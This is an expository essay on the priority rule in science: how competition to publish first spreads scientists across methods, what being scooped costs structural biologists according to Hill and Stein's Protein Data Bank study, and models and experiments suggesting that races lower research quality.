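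The scientists spread out because they have to share the prize. If a funder instead paid everyone the same for their effort, no one would have a financial reason to leave A, and a scientist who wanted to use the method that works would stay there. The same would be true if everyone on a successful method got a full prize. A funder could reach the ideal split of six and four by paying each scientist for how much they raised the chance of solving the problem. But the funder would then need to know what would have happened without each scientist, whereas the priority rule requires only a record of who published first.

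The example also shows that the rule draws some scientists away from the popular method but still leaves too many on it. The eighth scientist on A raises that method's chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points but receives an eighth of its reward, and most of that share would otherwise have gone to the other seven. On B, the same scientist would have raised the chance of success by five percentage points.

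Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If B is hopeless for one person working alone but otherwise has the same chances as before, no scientist will switch to it alone, and all ten will stay with A. His remedy was a laboratory head who can move several people together. If two scientists switch to B at once, each raises their expected share from 8 to 9 percent, and the group again settles at eight on A and two on B.

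### What scientists would have to know

In these calculations, everyone knows each method's prospects and how many others are using it. Kitcher anticipated the objection that real scientists don't know this. He replied that they have a rough sense of when a method is overcrowded, and that precise probabilities are a harmless idealisation of it. This seems fair when the methods are familiar and people talk openly about their work. It is less convincing for secretive fields like structural biology, where a team may not know how many rivals it has.

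Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, built a model in which scientists start out knowing much less. Possible approaches to a topic are points on a landscape, and the height of each point shows how much that approach would yield. Scientists learn the terrain only by exploring it. Some are followers, who build on what others have done, and some are mavericks, who avoid it. In mixed groups, the mavericks stimulated the followers to produce more. So a community can benefit from diversity even when nobody can calculate the odds, but in this model the diversity comes from differences in how scientists search and doesn't require a prize.

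In practice, a prize is not the only way to spread scientists across different methods. Viola (2015), in *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science can play a major part. A funding agency, for instance, could set aside money for an unpopular method. Viola also argues that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult. A crystallographer might need years of training to switch. Kitcher listed stubbornness and national loyalty among the things that may keep a minority working on an unpopular idea. His model shows that competition for priority could produce a good division of labour, but not how much of the diversity in real science comes from that competition.

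### Second results and uneven credit

Strevens's argument and the case for rewarding only the first team both assume that a second result adds little. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that this takes for granted that findings would replicate. If many would not, a second result is valuable as a check, and a rule that gives little or no credit for it systematically discourages replication.

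The value of the check depends on how often scientists are wrong. Suppose that each of two teams has a 70 percent chance of getting the right answer, and that when both are wrong they give the same answer one time in ten. If the second team reaches the same answer as the first, the chance that the answer is right rises from 70 to 98 percent. If each team were right 99 percent of the time, the second result could raise that chance by at most one percentage point. Romero's objection is therefore stronger for small experiments with noisy data than for protein structures, where the archive checks each model against the data and gross errors are easier to spot.

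A scooped team's result can also be a better check than an ordinary replication, because the team can't adjust its analysis to match a published answer. The close agreement between the Leiden and Irvine structures is therefore good evidence that both are right, though Leiden would get no credit for it under the strict rule.

Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, question whether the rule rewards people fairly even when they are first. They argue that scientists can credit only the people they have heard of, and that a well-connected colleague's paper will reach most of them sooner. They conclude that the rule can disadvantage members of underrepresented or marginalised groups. Merton had similarly noticed that famous scientists' contributions attract more attention than those of unknown ones, which he called the Matthew effect.

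Unequal credit could also undermine Kitcher's defence of the rule. In the example with ten scientists, suppose that whenever both methods succeed, the larger group on A gets all the credit because it has more friends to spread the news. Anyone who moves alone to B then wins only if B succeeds and A fails, and the chance of that is about 4 percent. Each scientist who stays on A has an 8 percent chance of winning, so nobody moves, and the chance of solving the problem remains at 80 percent. The case is extreme, but it shows that scientists will take up unpopular methods only if they trust their colleagues to credit them for being first.

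### Made or not made

Another of Kitcher's assumptions matters more to whether races make research worse. He supposed that any answer a method delivers is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". The scientists in his model can choose what to work on but not how carefully to do it. A protein structure doesn't fit this all-or-nothing description well, because a team can get the structure right overall and still leave parts of it blurred or badly modelled.

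The assumption removes any conflict between speed and care, so the model can't be used to show that the priority rule is harmless to quality. Economists have since built models in which teams decide how long to keep improving their work, and in these models the fear of losing the race can lead teams to stop sooner.

Even in the simple example, scientists have a reason to hurry. Suppose eight scientists work on A and two on B, and the eight could skip some of their checks to guarantee that they finish first whenever both methods succeed. Each one's expected share of the prize would rise from 8.5 to 10 percent. The two on B would gain even more by doing the same, since their shares would rise from 9 to 15 percent. If both groups skipped their checks, each would again finish first in half of the cases where both methods succeed, and everyone's share would return to its original level.

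## What being scooped costs

A team has more reason to skip its checks when it would lose more by coming second. Classic economic models of research races assume a strict priority rule, under which the second team gets nothing. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found a much smaller loss in structural biology, where papers that came second received 21 percent fewer citations than the papers that beat them.

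### Finding the teams that lost

The loss from being scooped is hard to measure because scooped projects often go unpublished, so a study of published papers includes only the scooped researchers who did best. This problem is worse in Bikard's collection of simultaneous discoveries. Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?* that the program used to compile it accepts a pair of papers only if each has at least five citations and at least three later papers cite both. The collection would therefore make second place look better than it is.

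The Protein Data Bank (PDB) avoids most of this problem because it normally releases deposited structures whether or not a paper follows. For each group of similar proteins, Hill and Stein counted the first structure released as the winner. The losers were structures that other teams, with no members in common with the winning team, had deposited before that release. These teams had already finished their structures, so they would probably have been first without the winning team.

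They also removed doubtful cases, including near-ties, in which the two releases were less than two weeks apart, and very large molecules that teams solve piece by piece over several years. That left 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, with one winner each and 1,668 losers in total, because a few races had three or more teams.

The order of release sometimes differs from the order of publication. Hill and Stein could find publication dates for both papers in 99 races, and the two orders agreed in 83 percent of them. If the method sometimes misidentifies the winner, the real penalty is somewhat larger than the measured one.

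### Making the comparison fair

Hill and Stein compared the loser of each race with the winner, so that both had worked on the same protein or a close relative. Comparing scooped papers with ordinary ones would be misleading, because teams race for important proteins. Structures in races received an average of 26 citations in five years, and other structures received 17.

This comparison would give the exact effect of being scooped if chance alone decided the winner. Chance matters a great deal, since a slow reviewer can delay a finished paper for weeks. But strong teams might win more often, and they would attract more citations even if they lost. Winning teams do seem to have been somewhat stronger. About 28 percent of winners came from one of the world's top 50 universities, against 22 percent of losers. Based on the teams' earlier records and institutions, winners could expect about 6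 percent more citations than losers. The structures were almost equally good, with an average resolution of 2.32 ångströms for winners and 2.33 for losers.

Hill and Stein adjusted for the teams' size, location, experience and past output, which reduced the citation penalty only from 24.5 to 20.8 percent. Differences they couldn't measure, such as skill at writing papers, may explain some of the remaining penalty. They calculated that these differences would have to matter about 16 times as much as the measured ones to explain all of it.

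### The loss to the paper

In the following table, the figures for scooped projects are the winners' averages minus the estimated penalties.

| | Winners | Scooped projects |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 88% | 85% |
| Published in a top-ten journal | 32% | 26% |
| Citations in five years | 28.8 | 22.8 |
| Among the year's most-cited 10% | 15% | 11% |

Most scooped teams still publish, probably because they have already done nearly all the work, but they are about 20 percent less likely than winners to publish in a top-ten journal. The winner receives 56 percent of the two papers' combined citations, so in this field the first team gets most of the credit only in the sense that it gets more than half. The data are compatible with a citation penalty anywhere from about 12 to 30 percent.

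Scooped projects also earned more citations than the average structure that nobody raced for (about 23 versus 17). A team might therefore do better to race for an important protein and lose than to work on an obscure one alone, although teams that enter races may differ from other teams in other ways.

The race between Irvine and Leiden had a close to average outcome. Irvine's paper in *Science* received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's paper in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* received 39, which is 25 percent fewer.

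Most of the citation penalty comes from where the losing paper is published. When both papers reached a ranked journal, the loser received about 16 percent fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4 percent when Hill and Stein controlled for journal. Readers therefore treat papers in equally prominent journals almost equally, and mainly editors and reviewers favour the winner.

The dates on which journals received papers also suggest that being scooped makes it harder to publish in a top journal. *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell* occasionally publish scooped papers, but 90 percent of these were already under review when the rival structure came out. Hill and Stein could not see rejected papers, so they could not rule out that some scooped teams decided not to try these journals. One publisher agreed to share its dates only anonymously, because it worried about public evidence that it published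 scooped papers.

The penalty also grows with the delay. Scooped papers published within a month of the winner received about as many citations as it did, while those published eight months later received about half as many. Part of this pattern may have nothing to do with priority, since a weak paper that several journals reject will come out late and attract few citations.

### Well-known and little-known teams

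Hill and Stein tested whether reputation reduces the harm of being scooped. They predicted each team's citations from its members' records and institution, and classed teams above the median as high-reputation. The winner's share of the citations depended on the reputations of both the winning and the scooped team.

| Winner | Loser | Winner's share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| High reputation | Low reputation | 65% |
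| Same reputation as loser | Same reputation as winner | 55% |
| Low reputation | High reputation | 46% |

Being first raises a team's share of the citations about 5 percentage points above half, and being better known raises it by 9 or 10. A little-known team that beats a famous one therefore gets less than half.

Hill and Stein explain this with a model of a busy reader who can't fully judge a paper. The reader forms an impression of the paper's quality, *s*, and also knows the average quality, α, of work from labs of that standing. The reader's estimate of the paper's quality is

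q = λ*s* + (1 − λ)α

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the reader can rely on the impression. The reader cites the first paper if *q*₁ + *f* is at least *q*₂, where *f* is a bonus for being first. If the two labs have the same standing, α cancels out and the bonus favours the winner. If the loser is better known, it has an advantage of (1 − λ) times the difference in α, and the winner gets less than half of the citations whenever that advantage is larger than *f*.

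The model assumes that the two papers are equally good. The archive's quality scores support this, since they differ little between high- and low-reputation teams in the same race. But the scores measure only the structure, and a famous lab may write a clearer paper or draw more biological insight from its result.

A well-known team that loses to a little-known rival still gets 54 percent of the citations, while a little-known team that loses to a well-known one gets 35 percent. Either team would gain 11 percentage points by winning instead. Because the little-known team starts from a smaller share, winning raises its citations by a larger proportion, so it may have at least as much reason to hurry.

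### Later careers

Hill and Stein also followed the members of both teams for five years, leaving out the papers from the race itself. About 70 percent of the winners published work on another structure, and losers were 4 percentage points less likely to. Losers were also 2 percentage points less likely to publish anything in the life and medical sciences. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many papers they published, but the losers' later work received 20 percent fewer citations.

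Scooped novices, who had published for seven years or less before the race, fared worst. They were 12 percent less likely to publish again than novices who won, and their later work received 34 percent fewer citations. For veterans, the citation gap was 16 percent.

These gaps seem large for the loss of one race. The scooped paper gets about six fewer citations, while winners' later papers collect almost 500 on average, so a 20 percent gap in those would be nearly 100 citations. Success could build on itself, for instance if a young winner gets a job or grant that the loser would otherwise have had. But the figures may also exaggerate the harm to those who stay in science. Scientists who stop publishing count as having no citations, and Hill and Stein's scale gives great weight to the difference between none and some. A few extra departures could therefore produce much of the novices' gap,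 but they would explain less of the veterans' gap because hardly any veterans stopped.

The career effects may also fade. Hill and Stein found no clear difference in citations over ten years between winners and losers as a whole, though fewer races were old enough to include.

### Teams scooped before they finish

The scooped teams discussed so far had all finished their structures, but a team scooped earlier in its project can still change its plans. Hill and Stein studied 1,778 projects in which the team had collected its X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when the rival's came out. These teams released their structures an average of 2.1 years after the winner, compared with about four months for teams that had already deposited theirs.

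The scooped teams seem to have used the time to make their papers different. They were more likely to report several structures, and their titles used the word "structure" less often and "function", "mechanism" or "analysis" more often. They also made more use of molecular replacement, which uses a known structure as a pattern for solving a similar one, so the winner's structure could save them some of the work.

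Hill and Stein use a small model to show why a scooped team might either speed up or slow down. Suppose a project is worth ln(1 + *m*) after *m* years of work, and each year costs 0.5. The team should stop when more work would add less value than it costs, which happens after one year. Now suppose a rival publishes just as the team begins, and the credit left for second place shrinks by about 10 percent a year. The team should then finish in 0.70 years if the work costs the same as before, but take 1.58 years and produce something more ambitious if the rival's paper halves the cost. Being scooped could also make the project not worth finishing.

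Teams that were scooped before depositing but persisted had a citation penalty of 28 percent, compared with 21 percent for those scooped after depositing. The true average loss for teams scooped before depositing is probably larger, because the archive has no record of those that gave up without depositing anything. Nobody knows how many gave up. If one in four did, and they got nothing for their work, the average loss would be 46 percent.

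### Outside structural biology

The penalty could be larger or smaller in other fields. Hill and Stein point out that a second paper may add less when there is one right answer, as with a protein structure. But experimental results benefit from confirmation, so a scooped crystallographer might get more credit than a scooped mathematician. Deposit dates may also help scooped crystallographers, because editors in a field without them have more reason to suspect that the second team copied the first.

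Few other studies measure the cost of being scooped. *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008) reports that the earliest papers in some research areas receive so many more citations than later ones that a scientist who wants citations may do better to write the first paper than the best. It found no such advantage in other areas. But most later papers in an area report different findings from the first, so they weren't scooped. Thompson and Kuhn (2020), whom Hill and Stein cite, studied patent races, which they identified from applications that the patent office had rejected for lack of novelty. They found that the winners went on to innovate more than the losers. Because patents bring profits as well as recognition, this result doesn't show how much credit a scooped scientist loses.

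### What scientists expect to lose

In September 2019, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project. The 822 who replied estimated how likely a rival was to scoop them before publication, and what would happen if a competing paper appeared in *Science*. Because this scenario is more dramatic than most races, Hill and Stein compared the answers with records from the whole archive and from a smaller group of races in which one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser found out soon after depositing.

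| | Scientists' estimate | Whole archive | Similar races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Scientists overestimated both their chance of being scooped and the share of citations they would lose if it happened. They put the chance at 27 percent and the loss at 59 percent, which makes an expected loss of 16 percent. In the similar races, the expected loss was about 1 percent. Respondents from little-known teams expected to lose slightly more of their citations if scooped than those from well-known teams did, 61 percent compared with 57.5 percent.

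"They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight. But the gap between perceived and actual harm may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Only 9 percent of the scientists contacted replied, and those who worry about rivals may have been more likely to answer. Respondents may also have counted partly overlapping papers as scoops, while the archive records only rival structures of similar proteins. Young scientists may have been thinking about their careers as well as the citations to one paper.

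A mistaken fear of being scooped can cause as much haste as a justified one, because a team has to decide when to stop working before it knows whether a rival is close. Suppose another month of refinement would earn a paper 1 percent more citations but add two percentage points to the chance of being scooped. If a scooped paper loses 21 percent of its citations, the added risk reduces expected citations by about 0.4 percent, and the month is worthwhile. If the team believes the loss is 59 percent, the expected reduction seems to be about 1.2 percent, so the team stops, just as it would if the loss really were 59 percent.

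Accurate information could correct a mistaken fear of being scooped, but a justified fear would remain until the rewards changed. A mistaken fear can also become more justified if uncorrected, because when most teams overestimate the danger and publish early, a team that keeps to its original schedule is more likely to be scooped.

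## Why the fear of being scooped shortens projects

How long a team should keep working depends partly on when its rivals will stop, and the rivals face the same question. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model this as a game between two equally able teams, each unsure whether the other is competing.

### Two teams in the dark

Both teams have the same idea, such as solving the structure of a particular protein. Each decides how much to invest in starting the project, which in structural biology means the time and money spent trying to grow a crystal. A team succeeds in starting with probability *g*, which rises with the amount invested, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. A team that fails to start gets nothing.

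A team that succeeds then chooses its maturation period, *m*. The quality of its work, *Q*(*m*), rises towards 1 the longer it works, but at a slowing rate. The finished project is worth its potential times its quality, *P* × *Q*(*m*), so a team that reaches a quality of 0.8 realises 80 percent of the project's potential. The first team to finish receives *a* times this value and the second receives *b* times, where *b* is no larger than *a*. Both teams discount later rewards at a rate of *r* per year.

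Neither team can observe the other's investment or progress. Each believes that its rival, if there is one, is equally likely to have started at any time from *D* years before it did to *D* years after. A team therefore never has reason to think it is ahead or behind.

### When to stop

A team with no possible rival should keep working as long as another month improves the work by a larger percentage than the delay reduces its value. It stops when *Q*′/*Q* = *r*, where *Q* is the work's quality, *Q*′ is the rate at which quality is improving, and *r* is the proportional rate at which delay reduces the work's value.

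When there may be a rival, delay also reduces the chance of finishing first. If the rival would work for *n* years, the team's chance of winning is

*w* = (1 − *g*) + *g*[1/2 + (*n* − *m*)/2*D*]

The first part covers the case with no rival. The square brackets contain the chance of beating a rival if there is one, which is one half when both teams work equally long. Each extra year lowers *w* by *g*/2*D*, as long as *m* and *n* differ by less than *D*.

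The team chooses *m* to maximise the discounted value of the project times its expected share of the credit:

e^(−*rm*) *P* *Q*(*m*) [*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*]

At the best *m*, the percentage gain in quality from a little more time just offsets the percentage losses from discounting and from the falling chance of winning. Expected credit falls by (*g*/2*D*)(*a* − *b*) per year. Since the teams are alike, Hill and Stein look for an equilibrium in which both choose the same *m* and neither could do better by changing its schedule alone. In that case *w* is 1 − *g*/2, and the stopping condition is

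*Q*′/*Q* = *r* + (*g*/2*D*)(*a* − *b*) / [(1 − *g*/2)*a* + (*g*/2)*b*]

Because *Q*′/*Q* falls as a project matures, anything that raises the right-hand side makes both teams stop sooner. This gives Hill and Stein's first proposition, that a more likely rival makes projects shorter and lower in quality. Teams also stop sooner when credit is split less evenly or when rivals tend to start closer together. If first and second place earn the same credit, the added term is zero and each team works as long as it would alone.

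### A worked example

This example uses *Q* = 1 − e^(−*m*), so the first year of work achieves 63 percent of a project's potential and the second year adds another 23. The discount rate is 10 percent a year, and *D* is half a year. First place earns a credit of 1 and second place 0.8, a penalty close to the one Hill and Stein measured. The last two rows use the strict priority rule instead.

| Chance of a rival | Credit for second place | Years worked | Quality |
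|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

Suppose a team has an even chance of having a rival and would get 80 percent as much credit for finishing second as for finishing first. Each month's delay lowers its chance of winning by about 4 percentage points, which reduces its expected credit by 0.9 percent. Discounting later credit reduces its value by another 0.8 percent. Another month is worthwhile only if it improves the work by more than 1.7 percent, which it no longer does after 1.8 years.

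In this example, the split of credit affects how long a team works more than the likelihood of a rival does. A team that is certain to have a rival but would keep most of the credit after losing works for 1.4 years, while a team with an even chance of a rival and no credit for finishing second works for 0.8 years.

Teams decide when to stop based on the split they expect. If two rival teams are equally matched, the 27 percent chance of being scooped that structural biologists expected in Hill and Stein's survey implies a 54 percent chance of having a rival. With that figure and the loss of citations the biologists expected, teams in the example would stop after 1.1 years, at a quality of 0.68. With the archive's figures, they would work for 2.3 years and reach 0.90. The numbers for quality and start times are invented, so the example is weak evidence of how much of the haste in real laboratories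 comes from exaggerated fear, but most of it could.

Sharing the credit also limits how far a race can speed up. Suppose a rival is certain, second place earns 0.8, and the two start times are known to be within four months of each other. Under the stopping condition, both teams would publish so early that either would do better to give up on winning, work for the full 2.4 years and collect 80 percent of the credit for a much better paper. But if one team did that, the other would no longer need to rush, so no single schedule is stable. Hill and Stein exclude such cases by assuming a wide enough range of start times. In this example, *D* has to be at least about five months, so the half-year used in the table is enough.

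### Why the most promising projects are the most rushed

A project's potential does not directly affect when a team stops working on it, because higher potential increases the gains and losses from waiting in the same proportion. If the chance of having a rival were the same, a team would spend as long on an obscure bacterial enzyme as on the COVID-19 spike protein.

A project's potential matters because it attracts rivals. Hill and Stein's second proposition is that teams invest more in starting projects with higher potential, which makes races for them more likely. Crowding makes a project less attractive, since each team expects a smaller share of the credit for hastier work, but Hill and Stein show that this can't cancel the attraction of higher potential. If the more promising of two projects drew no more investment than the other, it would be no more crowded, and teams could do it at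 least as well. It would then be worth more to each team, so teams would invest more in it.

The third proposition combines the first two. Projects with higher potential attract more rivals, so teams finish them sooner and do them worse.

The worked example can include this step if the chance of starting a project is the square root of the amount invested. For a project with a potential of 1, each team then has a 34 percent chance of starting, works for 1.9 years and reaches a quality of 0.85. If the potential doubles, the chance rises to 64 percent, but the time falls to 1.7 years and quality to 0.81. The loss of quality, measured against a project with no rival, is almost twice as large at the higher potential. Each lost point is also worth twice as much, so the value lost is nearly four times as great.

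In the model, this loss is wasteful because a planner who wanted results soon, but did not care which team produced them, would stop at the same point as a team without a rival.

### If the loser gets nothing

Hill and Stein built on the model in *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017). In that model, researchers also decide how long to develop an idea in secret, but the loser gets nothing and nobody chooses which projects to enter. Researchers have breakthroughs at random times after some event opens up a field, and each can publish only after having one.

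Their 2013 working paper of the same title gives a numerical example in which the payoff from an idea grows by 5 percent a year, writing it up has a fixed cost, and researchers discount the future at 10 percent a year. A researcher alone in the field would develop the idea for 13.9 years. If she has one rival, who takes a year on average to have the same breakthrough, she publishes after 0.93 years, because the risk of being scooped has the same effect as raising her discount rate from 10 to 110 percent a year. Her work, net of the fixed cost, is then worth about a twentieth of what it would have been without the rival.

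This fall is much steeper than any in the example based on Hill and Stein's model, partly because ideas mature so slowly here that each year of waiting gains her little. In the same formula, each additional rival adds another 100 percentage points to the effective discount rate, so with five rivals she would publish after about ten weeks.

In the model, two kinds of scientific progress have opposite effects on the quality of research. If researchers start having ideas faster, everyone has more to fear from rivals and publishes less mature work. If they become better at developing ideas, so that a month's work adds proportionally more, waiting becomes more worthwhile and the work improves. When breakthroughs in a field are becoming more frequent, researchers who have their ideas later spend less time on them than those who had theirs early.

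Bobtcheff and colleagues also consider a race between a "hare", who has breakthroughs often, and a "tortoise", who has them rarely. The hare spends longer on each idea because her opponent is less likely to scoop her. Among direct competitors, the most inventive researchers should therefore be the most careful. Across separate fields the relationship should reverse, because fields full of hares are more competitive. A study comparing strong and weak laboratories could therefore find that those with more frequent breakthroughs also do better work, even if competition was making everyone's work worse.

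### Haste without a rival

Scientists may also have reason to hurry when nobody is competing with them. The philosopher Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, considers a scientist who wants as much credit as possible per year. She decides how sure to be of each result before submitting it. If she wants a probability *p* that the result will hold up, she can complete *s*(*p*) studies a year, and the surer she wants to be, the fewer she completes. Her expected credit per year is

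*s*(*p*) × [*p* β *c* + (1 − *p*) α *d*]

where β is the chance that reviewers accept a correct result, α the chance that they accept a wrong one, and *c* and *d* the credit for each once published. The benefit to society has the same form, but with the social value of correct and wrong results in place of *c* and *d*.

Heesen assumes that credit for correct results matches their social value, and that wrong results get more credit than they are worth to society. Under these assumptions, he proves that a scientist never aims for more certainty than is best for society, and aims for less except in special cases. If reviewers caught every error, scientists would aim for the level of certainty that is best for society.

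One of his examples has *s*(*p*) = 1 − *p*². Suppose reviewers accept all correct results and a quarter of wrong ones, and both earn the same credit. The scientist then does best by submitting results that have a 48 percent chance of holding up. If wrong results are worth nothing to society, the best level for society is 58 percent. At 48 percent, she completes 16 percent more studies than would be ideal, and more of them are wrong. If each published error does as much harm as a correct result does good, the best level for society rises to 65 percent. It never reaches 100 percent, because a scientist who insisted on certainty would never publish.

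Heesen counts a result as correct unless other scientists find an error in it, even if nobody has tried to repeat it. His model therefore leaves out undetected errors and probably understates the conflict between seeking credit and working carefully.

Scientists may rush even when they have no rivals, so hurried work alone is not evidence that they fear being scooped. Better evidence would be that they hurry more when they are more likely to have rivals. Hill and Stein's model predicts this, but Heesen's does not.

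Heesen's scientist weighs credit deliberately, but rewards can also change science through selection, if scientists who rush are more likely to get jobs. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated a population of scientists in which successful habits spread. Scientists who collect smaller samples finish sooner but learn less from each study. When the rewards favoured whoever published first, the population evolved towards smaller samples and less reliable results.

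The effect was weaker when second results earned more, which agrees with Hill and Stein's model, and when studies took longer to set up. Longer set-up probably weakens the effect because cutting corners then saves a smaller share of the total time. If a study takes ten days to set up and one day per observation, reducing the sample from 50 to 25 shortens it by 42 percent. If the set-up takes 100 days, the same reduction shortens it by 17 percent. Like the other models, the simulation shows only that priority rewards could produce hasty work.

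### A race in the laboratory

Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, tested whether people behave this way. They recruited 260 students at Arizona State University and settled the analysis plan before collecting the main data. Each student saw a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue, and had to guess which colour was in the majority. The split ranged from 13 to 12 to 17 to 8. Students could turn over one tile per second and guess whenever they liked. After seeing six yellow tiles and one blue, for example, a student who guessed yellow would be right about 88 percent of the time.

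Some students played alone for 20 minutes, gaining 15 cents for each correct guess and losing 15 for each wrong one. The others played against the record of an earlier student who had played alone. If that student had already guessed a grid correctly, the later player had been scooped and could neither gain nor lose money on it.

Competition led students to turn over 3.7 fewer tiles per grid (95 percent interval 2.4 to 5.0) and lowered their chance of guessing correctly by 7 percentage points (interval 3 to 11). They gave up accuracy for speed even though the penalty for a wrong guess equaled the reward for a correct one.

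Competitors might work harder instead of guessing early if that could also win them the race. To test this, Tiokhin and Derex had half of the students solve an arithmetic problem before turning over each tile, so that they could beat a rival by calculating faster. Students in competition solved the problems no faster than those playing alone. They turned over 3.1 fewer tiles, and their accuracy was again 7 points lower. Earlier experiments had found that competition increases effort, but in most of them working harder was the only way to win. Tiokhin and Derex suggest that their students preferred guessing early because it was easier, though they acknowledge that the arithmetic may have been too simple for students to speed up much.

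The students playing alone already had some reason to hurry, because quicker guesses let them attempt more grids in their 20 minutes. Heesen's model includes a similar incentive. Students in competition played a fixed set of grids, so guessing early earned them no extra attempts, although it let them leave sooner. The experiment therefore compares a race with another situation that encourages speed, and the difference might have been larger if the students playing alone had no reason to hurry.

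The experiment is also simpler than a scientific race in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. The students played against people who had not been racing, so the two sides could not keep pushing each other to hurry. They also could not switch to a grid with less competition, whereas scientists can switch to a less competitive problem. And because the grids were unrelated, a mistake on one did not make later grids harder. Scientists who build on their own results may be more careful because an early mistake can make their later work harder.

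### If rivals could see each other

In both Hill and Stein's model and the Toulouse model, teams don't know how much progress their rivals have made. That assumption fits structural biology, but in other fields people discuss unfinished work at conferences. Such openness would help a team that learned it had no rival. In the worked example, that team could take its full 2.4 years.

Openness can make the race worse for teams that do have a rival. Bobtcheff and colleagues point out that if two researchers know they had the same idea at the same time, and the loser gets nothing, neither lets the idea mature at all. Each would rather publish just before any date the other plans, right back to the first day.

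When the runner-up gets 80 percent of the credit, the same reasoning shortens projects less. In the worked example, a rushed paper that comes first after one year is worth as much to its team as a careful paper that comes second after 2.4 years, so neither team would want to publish in less than a year. One team would publish after a year, at a quality of 0.63, and the other after 2.4 years, at a quality of 0.91. If a team has an even chance of having a rival and can see whether it has one, the first paper on the protein has an average quality of 0.77. If teams work in secret, the average is 0.83.

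But teams rarely start on the same day, and a visible head start relieves some of the pressure. A team that knew its only rival was a year behind could safely work for two years, because the rival would have nothing to gain by publishing sooner. These calculations also leave out the possibility that scientists who see that a topic is crowded may choose another one.

### Reputation and luck

A team might take more care if poor work damaged its reputation. In the models so far, low quality reduces a team's reward but does no further harm. Suppose that in the worked example a paper also loses half a point of value for every point by which its quality falls short of 1. Every team then works about five months longer. A team without a rival reaches a quality of 0.94, and a team certain to have one reaches 0.84. The gap between them shrinks from 0.15 to 0.10, but the team with a rival still spends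 a year less on the project.

A heavier penalty would narrow the gap further, but scientists who make mistakes don't always face one. Heesen notes that researchers often go on citing work that others have failed to reproduce, even after it has been retracted. Tiokhin and Derex add that the reward comes at publication, while any penalty comes later and only if somebody checks. The students in their experiment learned immediately whether they were wrong, and lost money if they were.

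Errors can also give slower rivals a chance to win. In Tiokhin and Derex's calculations, the best strategy against an opponent who turns over very few tiles is to turn over many, because such an opponent is often wrong and leaves the reward unclaimed. This discourages haste only where others can tell that the first paper is wrong. Otherwise, the slower team is still scooped.

Hill and Stein also assume that a given amount of work always produces the same quality, but growing a good crystal is partly luck. Suppose a team can grow a new crystal every three months, each with a quality equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and must decide when to stop. If delay reduces the expected reward by 10 percent a year, as for a team with no rival, the team should hold out for a quality above 0.80, which takes five attempts on average. If delay reduces it by 32 percent a year, as it did at the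 stopping point for the team that was certain to have a rival, the team should accept anything above 0.67, which takes three attempts on average. The average quality of the accepted crystals falls from 0.90 to 0.83.

When quality depends on luck, the fear of being scooped still lowers standards, but the effect is harder to see in individual projects. A team that grows an excellent crystal on its first attempt finishes both quickly and well, while an unlucky team may take years and settle for a worse crystal. Irvine, which was both faster and more precise than Leiden, may have been lucky with its crystal. Comparing fast projects with slow ones would therefore understate the harm done by haste. A better test compares projects likely to have rivals with projects that are not.

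## Competition, speed and quality in structural biology

Researchers cannot directly observe how likely a team thought it was to have a rival. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein instead compare proteins by their potential, because their model predicts that the most promising ones attract more rivals and that their first structures are rushed and lower in quality.

### Three measures of quality

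Hill and Stein combine three scores from the Protein Data Bank: resolution, R-free and Ramachandran outliers. Lower values are better for all of them.

Resolution is the smallest distance between planes in the crystal lattice that the X-ray data can show. Below 1.5 ångströms, individual atoms are visible and models contain almost no errors. Above 4 ångströms, the positions of individual atoms are meaningless, and only larger features such as coils and sheets are visible. A team can improve resolution by growing better crystals or by adjusting how it exposes them to the X-rays.

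Crystallographers differ in where they set the resolution limit for a given crystal, as Read and Kleywegt (2009) point out in *Case-controlled structure validation*, so Hill and Stein slightly overstate the case when they say that nothing about resolution is subjective. These differences would bias the comparison only if teams working on important proteins tended to set the limit differently from others.

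R-free measures how well the finished model fits the data. Crystallographers compare the amplitude of each diffraction spot, *F*, with the amplitude that the model would produce:

R = Σ |*F*(observed) − *F*(model)| / Σ *F*(observed)

A perfect model scores 0 and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63. Because fitting the model to noise in the data can lower the score, crystallographers set aside about a tenth of the data before refinement, and R-free is the score on that tenth alone. Further refinement can lower R-free, but the resolution limits how far. As a rule of thumb, for structures with a resolution of 2 ångströms or better, R-free should be no more than 0.05 plus a tenth of the resolution, or 0.25 at 2 ångströms.

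Ramachandran outliers are amino acids where the protein's backbone has an implausible shape in the model. A few are real, but most are mistakes. They make up 0.9 percent of the amino acids in the average structure from a university or company.

Hill and Stein convert each score to standard deviations, reverse it so that higher means better, and sum the three to form an index. One standard deviation of resolution is about 0.5 ångströms, somewhat more than the 0.35 ångström difference between the Irvine and Leiden structures.

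### Predicting a protein's potential

The archive held 128,876 X-ray structures when Hill and Stein downloaded their data in 2018. They kept only projects that produced a single structure, and only the first structure of each protein, because later ones are not competing to be first. They also dropped structures with missing scores and structures of membrane proteins, which are exceptionally hard to crystallise. That left 20,434 structures, 16,215 from universities and companies and 4,219 from structural genomics groups.

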